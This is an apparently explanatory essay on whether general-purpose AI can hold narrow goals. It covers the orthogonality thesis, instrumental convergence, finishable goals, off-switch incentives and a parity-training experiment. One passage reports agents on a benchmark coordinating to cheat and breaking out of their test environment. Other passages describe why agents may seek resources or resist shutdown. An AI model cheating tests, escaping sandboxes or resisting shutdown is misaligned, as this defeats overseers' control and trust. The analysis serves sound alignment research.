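# Whether broad general-purpose competence can coexist with training toward narrow goals

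## What do "broad competence", "narrow goal" and "narrow training data" mean?

Artificial intelligence researchers have long sorted systems into narrow and general ones. A narrow system does one job, such as playing chess or recognising faces. A general-purpose system, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, does many. The word "narrow" can describe what a system can do, what it aims at, and the data its developers trained it on. In older systems the three nearly always went together, so there was little reason to distinguish them. In a language model they can differ. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) argues that narrow systems might cost less to run, have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to verify. Whether a developer can get those benefits by narrowing a system's job or its training data depends on whether one kind of narrowness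 produces the others.

### Three properties under one word

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks, that needs retraining for anything new, and that has a narrow scope of capability. This definition covers both the purpose of the training and the resulting competence, whereas definitions of general-purpose AI mostly cover competence alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends the term to systems that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks, and excludes self-driving cars as narrow.

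Some systems can be classed as narrow or general depending on which property is considered. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) classes both Go programs and large language models as domain-specific. Aguirre notes that people sometimes call language models narrow because they are trained on a single task, predicting words, but considers this misleading because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the result is surprisingly general. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact.

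Broad competence is the ability to do well on many unrelated kinds of task, including tasks the training did not cover. A narrow goal concerns only one task or domain. Narrow training data, or specialised data, comes from a single domain, such as chemistry or Python code.

A chess engine is narrow in all three respects. It can only play chess, though it may find moves that no human could predict, as Aguirre remarks. It selects moves that lead towards winning, and anything it learned, it learned from chess. Some engines needed no training data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as consisting entirely of knowledge its engineers wrote in by hand.

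Suppose a telephone company wants an assistant to answer questions about bills. It will probably rent access to another company's general-purpose model instead of building its own. It will then connect the model to the customer database and instruct it to discuss only billing. The assistant has a narrow job, but the model can still translate French and write Python, because the instructions do not remove those abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines any system that runs on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, so its definition includes the billing assistant.

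The word "goal" is ambiguous in this example. Aguirre points out that a Go program's goal of winning is exactly what its developers trained it to do, whereas developers train a chatbot partly to predict text and partly to be helpful, and the user supplies the goal of the moment. Aguirre adds that a system may also come to have goals only loosely related to its training objective. So "the assistant has a narrow goal" might mean that its instructions are narrow or that the model itself is disposed to pursue only billing matters. The telephone company has given the assistant narrow instructions, but it has no direct evidence about the model's dispositions.

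A specialist model can be trained on both broad and narrow data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general-purpose model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Its earlier training data was broad, and only the radiological images are narrow. According to Michaud and colleagues, domain-specific models today are typically general models given extra training on one task, rather than models trained from scratch. They also observe that the most competent systems in any particular domain are general ones. The best models at mathematics, for example, also know about Roman history and home cooking. We can therefore learn little from a general model with extra training about what narrow data could achieve alone.

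### Skill and the ability to acquire it

"Competence" also has two senses, and Chollet's paper is the standard reference for the distinction. It can mean skill at a given task or the ability to acquire new skills, which Chollet identifies with intelligence. In people the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. Many researchers in the 1970s expected a strong chess program to need such an ability too. Deep Blue played well without it, and neither the machine nor the knowledge gained in building it carried over to anything except similar board games.

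Chollet's explanation is that developers can "buy" skill, either by writing knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. For example, a program could store every situation it has met along with a good response, and handle each new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough examples it could master any video game, but it would still have almost no capacity to deal with a game it had not seen. Chollet's real-world example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

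A fair measure must therefore account for what the system started with. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. The definition applies to a stated range of tasks and adjusts for how much they differ from what the system has encountered before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

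On this account, generality is a matter of degree, so the stated range matters. Humans can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since computers easily play far better. In practice, "broad" competence means competence across the tasks that people care about.

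In 2019 Chollet judged that the neural networks of the time had skill but little ability to generalise, though he allowed that later methods might do better, and they have. His paper proposed a test built from unfamiliar puzzles. The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. In the latter set-up it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not call this human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. But current models plainly have some ability to learn new skills, in addition to the many they already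 have.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network: a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input text into a prediction of what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Training needs a number that measures how bad the predictions are. This number is the loss. For a single token it is usually

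loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model was certain and right, the loss is 0. If it gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69, and at one tenth it is about 2.3. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens.

Training then repeats one step a huge number of times. The software works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it:

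θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇J(θ(old)),

where θ stands for the weights, J for the average loss, ∇J for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for a small step size. Nothing in this rule confines a change to one topic. The same weights serve every subject, so a step that improves predictions about chemistry may also alter what the model does with poetry.

Developers apply the rule in stages, changing the data and the scoring method as they go. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the details of every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens of varied text, including web pages and scientific papers. Because that text contains the results of many human activities, from proofs to recipes, a model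 has to learn something of each activity to predict the text well. Most of a language model's breadth comes from this stage.

The next stage is midtraining, in which the model still predicts text, but on a smaller and more selective collection, in this case 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024 and notes that it has no agreed definition. The working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) is any phase between pretraining and the final training that mixes specialised data with some of the general data.

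The remaining stages turn a predictor of text into something people can use. In fine-tuning, the developers train the model further on a smaller dataset, usually of example answers for it to imitate. Olmo 3 also went through preference tuning, in which the training data pairs a better answer with a worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating examples, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a program that checks the result, while for conversation it often draws on human judgements.

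These later stages are small by comparison. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and midtraining took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about nine. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the final stages at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the total. Ettinger and colleagues also trained experimental versions by going straight from the base model to RL on one kind of problem, such as mathematics or code. The mathematics version was trained on nearly six trillion tokens of varied data before its narrow final training, so calling its data narrow or broad means little without naming the stage.

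### Transfer, forgetting and unfamiliar data

Transfer is the effect that training on one kind of task has on performance on another. It can be positive, zero or negative. Liu and colleagues trained small models on web text, replacing a fifth of it with computer code for the later part of training in some models, and then fine-tuned each model on a single task. In a model with a billion weights, the added code cut the final loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, which means the typical probability of the right next token rose from about 11% to about 15%. The loss on school mathematics fell only slightly, from 0.942 to 0.927, and the loss on science exam questions rose slightly, from 1.858 to 1.873.

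Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during later training. Liu and colleagues measure it as the rise in loss on the original kind of data:

forgetting = J(after) − J(before),

where J is the loss on web text that the model has not seen, and "before" and "after" refer to the fine-tuning. An average of this sort is a blunt instrument. A small rise could mean that the model got slightly worse at everything, or that it lost one skill completely and kept the rest.

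A new ability or habit extends beyond its training examples if it also appears on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike what the model was trained on. Chollet's scale ranks generalisation by how broad it is. A program shows local generalisation if it learns from thousands of labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs and can then sort similar new photographs. A household robot that can make coffee in any kitchen shows broad generalisation, since its designers could not have foreseen every kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. When a model has been trained on trillions of tokens of text, it is often hard to be sure that a test is unfamiliar, so Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between the problems for their RL experiments and the earlier training data.

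### Three questions

Results about what a model can do should be kept separate from results about what it does, because capability and behaviour may not generalise in the same way. Test scores show capability, while the choices a model makes when it has several options show behaviour. For example, the billing assistant may be able to write a sonnet but still decline to, and further training could change its willingness without affecting its ability.

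The relation between broad competence, narrow goals and specialised data raises several questions. One is whether a generally capable system can have a narrow goal. Philosophers have approached this through the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Which goals training tends to produce is a separate, empirical question.

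The question of whether specialised data gives only specialised skill has two parts. One is whether a developer can make a model strong at chemistry, for example, by training it on chemistry alone. The other is whether training in one field improves a model's work in others.

A developer who fine-tunes a model to behave a certain way in one setting may want the behaviour to stay there or to spread to other settings. Much of the recent research on whether trained behaviour spreads concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour then behaves harmfully in many unrelated settings.

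## Can a generally capable system have a narrow goal?

The main philosophical argument that a generally capable system can have a narrow goal is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out for artificial agents in *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. His examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever and making as many paperclips as possible.

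"Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom or good taste in goals. The case for the thesis is easiest to see in a program that searches for plans. Such a program needs a rule for scoring plans and a method for finding plans with high scores, and a programmer can improve the method without changing the rule. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, concludes that we cannot infer how well a system optimises from what it optimises, or vice versa.

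Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a system that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a very capable system with a simple goal.

The thesis only concerns what is possible, so it doesn't help a developer produce a particular goal. Bostrom makes this explicit in a footnote, though he also suspects that calculating pi would be an easier goal to build in than human values. That is plausible if a programmer writes the goal down directly, but nobody writes a language model's goals that way. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and the goals behind that behaviour may differ from the ones the developers intended. Soares compares this with evolution, which selected strictly for passing on genes and produced people who value love, justice and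 good food, and who use birth control. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation guarantee some gap between the intended objective and the result, even if the developers specify the objective perfectly.

### Would an intelligent system outgrow a narrow goal?

Many people feel that a really intelligent system would see that paperclips are not worth a lifetime's work. One version of this objection is that enough intelligence brings true beliefs about what is good, and that such beliefs motivate whoever holds them. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate action without a desire. Bostrom also offers replies that don't rely on Hume. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any such belief, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the belief at all.

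Bostrom treats arguments about irrational preferences in a similar way. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom answers that the man could still be excellent at planning, and so intelligent in the sense that matters for the thesis. Even if some moral facts would motivate every fully rational agent, a system might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

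These replies depend on defining "intelligence" only as skill at achieving goals, which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected to in 2021. The standard argument that AI could destroy humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the prospect of superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest, presumably including ethics. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument uses two notions of intelligence. In their view, a system with only instrumental intelligence might keep making paperclips, but a generally intelligent one could reflect on its goal and drop it.

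In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) accepts that a generally capable system could reflect on its narrow goal but doubts that it would change it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. Keeping its present goal will nearly always lead to more, so it does not switch. Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A system that values only victories at Go can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means "fewer victories", the system will correctly conclude that killing everyone would not be bad.

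The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow view and recognise a worthier goal. Häggström replied that a system that did so never had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until something better came along. This defends the thesis, but it does so by making stability part of what having a final goal means, and an actual trained network may not have a final goal in so strict a sense. Häggström also leaves open whether objective moral truths, if there are any, could change the conclusion.

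Even a strict maximiser would sometimes change its goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and offers it a deal. The captor will make and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and will otherwise destroy the maximiser and every paperclip the captor can find. On most theories of rational choice, the maximiser should accept. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible with any given environment, from a weak one, on which each pairing is compatible with some environment. Examples like this count only against the strong version. For developers, this means a narrow goal may be stable in one setting and not in another.

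One could also define intelligence more broadly. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence, and that researchers could aim for machines able to disagree about final goals. That may well be a better ideal for AI research. But a system without this ability could still be brilliant at chemistry or fraud, which is enough for the weak thesis.

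### Does general intelligence need the freedom to change its goals?

*General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* examines whether robust alignment, meaning dependable agreement with human values and intentions, is compatible with the abilities that make a system general. It argues that such a system must explore, adapt and develop goals on its own, and that these abilities may lead it to views and behaviour that differ from human norms. It attributes this divergence to open-ended intelligence rather than a design flaw. An earlier preprint, *The General Constraining Arguments of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), concludes that "under some reasonable assumptions" these systems will at some stage form their own intents and objectives.

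The argument depends heavily on what "develop goals" means. A general system certainly has to set itself new instrumental goals. For example, an automated chemist working with an unfamiliar compound must decide to purify it, then decide how. It is much less clear that the chemist must also be able to give up chemistry. For the argument to work, there must be some reason why flexibility about means should extend to ends. Goal integrity, which Häggström describes as an agent's tendency to protect its present goal, is a reason to expect the opposite in an agent that plans strictly by that goal. The preprint's final conclusion, that nobody can exclude a runaway general intelligence, is more cautious than its premises suggest. It is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, since a narrow goal can be possible even if nobody can guarantee it.

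Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to the thesis on different grounds and directs the objection at language models in particular. The argument begins with the frame problem, which is that a system cannot check every consequence that might be relevant to a decision. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could score them all. Living things cope because their values direct their attention to what matters. Language models rely instead on having learned which continuations are plausible, and they learned this from human writing, which mixes knowledge and values.

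Heylighen infers that the thesis does not apply to language models. A model asked to design a paperclip factory will not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. A system forced to judge everything by one measure would lose these learned filters and face the combinatorial explosion again, so it could function only in a small niche.

The numbers do rule out exhaustive search, but a maximiser doesn't need it. Soares's imaginary program only looks for an action that scores relatively well in the time available. Heylighen's first number applies to every game a chess engine plays, yet the engine still plays only to win, using rules of thumb or learned judgement about positions. Heylighen is right that rules of thumb from chess do not carry over to other subjects, but a system can have a broad sense of what is relevant without having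 a sense of what is right. Soares points out that a system may know a great deal about human concepts, and use this knowledge in its plans, without the knowledge changing its objective.

Heylighen is more persuasive about the values a language model starts with. Training on human text gives the model a mixture of human values along with its knowledge, so it would be strange for pretraining to produce a single alien goal. This makes some combinations of competence and goal less likely, but still possible. The mixture also may not survive later training. Emergent misalignment shows that developers cannot assume unethical answers are practically ruled out.

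### Why a narrow goal can lead to wide-ranging behaviour

A goal can concern only paperclips and still give an agent reasons to interfere with almost everything. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky (2016) compares this to two people traveling to Toronto and Tokyo who both begin by taking a car to the airport.

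Bostrom lists five of these intermediate goals:

- **Self-preservation:** an agent that still exists tomorrow can do more for its goal.
- **Goal-content integrity:** it will do more if it still has the same goal tomorrow.
- **Cognitive enhancement:** better reasoning usually leads to better decisions.
- **Better technology:** it produces more of what the agent values from the same inputs.
- **More resources:** matter, energy and computing power serve almost any purpose.

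None of this requires fear or ambition. Soares borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot fetching milk takes the safer road because it can't deliver the milk if it is destroyed. Limiting a goal to a small region does not remove the incentive to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that cares only about what happens on one planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to build defences around the planet, or computers to plan its affairs in more detail. This incentive is weaker if resources are hard to obtain or if equally powerful rivals have already taken them.

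Some recent behaviour of AI agents resembles this. In 2026 OpenAI tested agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible to solve legitimately. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that more than 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate cheating, and hundreds had broken out of their test environment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, noted that the agents worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful, without any specific plan for how it would help them cheat. The agents sought general-purpose resources even though their assignments were narrow, but we cannot infer from this that they were maximising anything.

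Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence, arguing that an agent could never list every obstacle to making paperclips. Termites would be one obstacle, and replacing wood with metal to stop them would introduce rust. Complete control is impossible, but instrumental convergence does not require it. An agent still gains something by removing the obstacles it foresees, and a person who may switch it off is easier to foresee than most other obstacles.

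In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) offers a more constructive criticism. He argues that the orthogonality thesis limits how general instrumental convergence can be, because if almost any goal can go with high intelligence, some goals will not generate these intermediate goals. A developer might look for harmless goals of this kind, and the obvious candidates are goals that an agent can finish.

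### The cauldron

Finishable goals are harder to write than they look. The standard example comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Suppose the broom is a program with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, and 0 if it is not.

There is no extra credit for a second cauldron or for an overflowing one. But the broom can never be quite certain of the outcome, so it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. For an action *a* this is

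E[U | a] = 1 × P(full | a) + 0 × P(not full | a) = P(full | a).

Maximising expected utility therefore means maximising the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose the broom has poured enough water to make this probability 99.99%. The cauldron might have a slow leak, or the camera might be faulty, and another bucket would raise the probability to 99.999%. The gain is only 0.99999 − 0.9999 = 0.00009, but the utility function includes no penalty for effort, so pouring has higher expected utility than stopping. The same is true of the next improvement, to 99.9999%, which adds only 0.000009. Because the probability never reaches exactly 1, some gain is always possible. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips, which can go on checking its count for ever if checking does not reduce its utility.

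*Task (AI goal)*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by affecting a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Setting a one o'clock deadline and requiring the cauldron to be at least 90% full do not make the broom's goal a task, because the broom could still raise the probability of meeting these terms. Changing how the broom chooses does help, for example by having it carry out any plan that gives at least a 95% probability of meeting them.

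| Probability that the cauldron is at least 90% full | Score for the maximiser | Verdict under the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.94 | not acceptable |
| 95% | 0.95 | acceptable |
| 99.99% | 0.9999 | acceptable |
| 99.999% | 0.99999 | acceptable |

Under the 95% rule, the broom gains nothing by moving from the second row to the third, or from the third to the fourth. It can find a good enough plan, carry it out and stop.

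The rule still allows endless effort, though it no longer requires it. The broom could meet the 95% requirement by flooding the workshop, by following a plan that does terrible damage after one o'clock, or by rewriting itself as a maximiser. A developer who sets a bounded goal of this kind still has to rule out harmful ways of reaching it.

One could instead keep the maximiser and penalise it for side effects. If each extra bucket reduced utility by 0.001, the broom would not add one for a gain of 0.00009. But it is hard to define a penalty that covers everything people care about. Yudkowsky considers penalising an action according to the number of things it affects. Once the system learns about gravity, it will calculate that every movement affects every particle, so the penalty no longer distinguishes between actions. He then considers penalising the difference between the resulting world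 and the world as it would have been had the system done nothing. A system that cures a patient's cancer could reduce this difference by making sure the patient still dies.

An off switch has similar problems. Suppose the programmer gives the broom a full score for shutting down when someone presses a button. If shutting down is a surer way to score than filling the cauldron, the broom has a reason to get the button pressed. If it is less sure, the broom has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing it. Yudkowsky shows that one way of balancing the two scores makes the system act as though nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. In 2017 Soares knew of no method that avoided all these problems.

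### Why every part must be bounded

Giving the whole system a limited goal is not enough if one of its parts has an unlimited one. Large programs contain many subprocesses, and Soares considers one that tries to make memory use as efficient as possible. Like the first broom, this subprocess may always have a slightly better arrangement to find. In an ordinary program this is harmless, since a memory manager can only move data around. But if the subprocess can plan and act as well as the rest of a very capable system, it may seek more time and computing power for its search, however modest the main task is.

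The same applies to safety measures. A component that keeps side effects as small as possible is itself a maximiser, and may go to great lengths to remove the last traces of the system's activity. This is why Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, requires "nothing open-ended anywhere", including in subroutines. People could in principle check this in a program they wrote line by line. But a neural network has no labelled subprocesses to inspect, so its developers would first have to find out whether training had created any subprocesses at all.

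### Task-directed AGI

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Yudkowsky proposed building one around limited tasks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AGI that carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Bostrom calls this kind of system a genie, and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative.

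A genie has several advantages over a sovereign. It can ask its users what they mean before and during a task. It needs only enough power for the job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its developers also have less to explain to it. Telling a system how to cure cancer without killing patients is difficult, but probably easier than giving it a complete account of what is good. According to Arbital, building a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

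Arbital acknowledges that the proposal has a political weakness, because a system that does whatever its users order tempts them to misuse it for as long as they have it. Yudkowsky also advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, since people who start with limited tasks may overlook problems that the limits only partly remove.

Arbital's *Limited AGI* presents the possibility of limiting a system's abilities as well as its tasks as one attraction of the approach, but gives two obstacles. The first is instrumental convergence. Becoming more capable helps with so many tasks that developers would have to block the incentive to do so throughout the system. The second is that a general system has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes. Both abilities come from the same general machinery, so a developer cannot build one to a high standard and the other to a low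 one.

Language models fit this description fairly well, since the same weights serve every subject. This makes their abilities hard to separate, but partial separation may still be possible. Researchers have tried to achieve it through pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, and unlearning, which suppresses particular knowledge.

### Narrow value learning

A system also has to learn what its users want from a task. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguishes ambitious value learning, in which a system learns people's long-term preferences well enough to act on them independently, from narrow value learning, in which it learns the short-term preferences that matter for the task. The billing assistant might learn that customers want refunds quickly and dislike repeating their account number, without learning what makes their lives go well.

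Arbital classifies task-directed AGI as having narrow goals, but in a discussion there Christiano doubted that waiting for human orders adds much safety. Suppose we modify a genie so that it usually predicts what its users would say and only occasionally asks them. Christiano argues that the new version will fail catastrophically only if the original would have or if it makes a bad prediction. Most bad predictions would do limited harm, because even a crude model of a person will rarely predict an order that leads to that person's death. Constant consultation is burdensome, because every longer-term decision needs a human, who may need advice from other AI systems, which in turn need humans to direct them.

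Yudkowsky replied that predicting people well enough is the hard part. A cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what humans would think of the long-term effects of AI-made burritos on society. A powerful search for plans its users would approve of could also find one that they approve by mistake and that kills them. Christiano thought such failures were avoidable, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

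Language models have since strengthened Christiano's argument in one respect. They have learned a lot about human approval from ordinary text, as Heylighen stresses, and can often tell what a user would object to. Yudkowsky's worry about search remains, because a model that predicts approval accurately in normal cases may be wrong in the unusual cases that a strong search finds. Keeping the preferences narrow reduces this risk only if the search itself is bounded.

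### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler questions whether we need a general agent. In his "comprehensive AI services" model, general ability belongs to a large collection of systems that each provide a service. One of these services is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task people want done. The collection produces agents, but they do not drive its progress. Drexler holds that such a collection is not equivalent to a single agent maximising a utility function, even if we can describe each of its members as a rational agent.

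Drexler argues that bounding a system's task does not require bounding its knowledge of the world. The main example is a translator, which will produce better translations if it knows about law, cooking and history, though its job is still only to translate. Drexler answers the worry about open-ended subprocesses by arguing that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. This holds if the developers stop at a good enough result. If they keep improving the translator for as long as any improvement is possible, the development process becomes open-ended even though the translator's job is still bounded.

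AI development since 2019 has partly matched Drexler's view. He expected that the best way to build broad abilities would be to combine well-focused ones. Developers have mostly trained a general model first and specialised it afterwards. But companies often use these models in ways that resemble Drexler's services. The billing assistant, like the translator, has broad knowledge and a bounded job.

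Drexler admits that the approach would mitigate the problems of controlling AGI without solving them. The same services could help malicious people, or help someone build a dangerous agent. He also says that further study is needed of the conditions under which a collection of services would avoid agent-like behaviour. For example, a company might connect a planning service to others that write code, buy computing power and send messages. If the planner were told to make as much money as possible, the collection as a whole would have an open-ended goal, even if each of the other services had a bounded task every time the planner called it.

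## Can a strong specialist be trained on specialised data alone?

Drexler's translator does one job but draws on broad knowledge. A developer who wanted the model's knowledge to be narrow too could train a translator, a chemistry model or a coding assistant only on data from its own field. Chess engines show that this sometimes works. To find out when it does, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which they controlled exactly which skills a model could learn from the data.

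### The parity experiment

The task uses parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. A network receives a string of 0s and 1s and has to give the parity of the bits at certain positions:

y = (x[i₁] + x[i₂] + … + x[iₖ]) mod 2,

where x is the string, i₁ to iₖ are the k positions that count, and "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. The answer is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The positions stay the same throughout training, but nobody tells the network what they are. It has to discover them from examples, each consisting of a string and the right answer.

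Michaud and colleagues combined several of these tasks by putting "control bits" in front of the string. Each control bit stands for one simple task with its own positions in the string. If one control bit is on, the network has to solve that task. If several are on, the task is composite, and the network has to give the parity of all those tasks' positions together. In the small version below, task A uses positions 1 and 4, and task B uses positions 2 and 6.

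| Control bits | String | Task | Bits that count | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101101 | A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 | 101101 | B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 101101 | A and B together | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The answer in the last row can come from adding all four bits or from adding the answers to A and B, which gives 0 + 1 = 1. The second method works for every string (if both answers are 1, their sum is 2 and the composite answer is 0), so a network that can already do the simple tasks has little left to learn.

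The real experiment used strings of 64 bits and four simple tasks that each depended on four bits, so the composite task depended on 16. The networks were small, with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 128 units each. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture containing equal shares of the four simple tasks and the composite task, and another 40 on the composite task alone.

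Of the networks trained on the mixture, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. Most of the 27 learned it within 200 million examples, of which a fifth, or 40 million, were composite. The networks trained only on composite examples all failed, even though they saw two billion of them, 50 times as many.

### Why the simple tasks helped

The composite examples contained enough information. Parity is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so a program that solves such equations could identify all 16 positions from little more than 64 examples. Training was difficult because it had to find the solution in small steps.

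Small steps work well when a partial solution is better than none, which is not the case for parity. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions can still do no better than guess, because the last bit reverses the answer half the time. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that sees the simple tasks can find each group of four separately and then learn to combine the four results.

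Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them. If they are right, networks with only one hidden layer should do worse, and they did. Only 19 of 40 learned the composite task from the mixture, and those took much longer. A further test suggested that the number of weights was probably not the reason. But even these networks learned faster than those trained on the composite task alone, although they had no second layer to combine the results, so the simple tasks must also have helped in some other way.

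The paper calls the task "fairly contrived" and leaves open whether real tasks show such strong effects. It also gives self-driving cars as a counterexample, since they do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

Another reason for caution is that the "broad" training data contained only parity problems. Most people would say this data came from a single domain and mixed easy problems with hard ones. The experiment shows that a skill can become practically unlearnable if the data leaves out the simpler skills it builds on, but not that those simpler skills must come from other domains. A developer who wants to train a specialist on specialised data should therefore check whether the field's own data covers the basics.

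### Specialists that learned from one domain

In some fields specialised data has been enough. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that knew only the rules, started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero needed about 20 million practice games of chess to become superhuman and 44 million to beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time.

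The method was general, but each network it produced was narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

Self-play also provides its own easy problems. In the first games both sides play badly, so the network can learn not to give away its queen before it has to learn anything subtle. Its opponent then improves as fast as it does. This may partly explain why AlphaZero could learn such a difficult skill from chess alone, while the parity networks could not learn theirs from composite examples.

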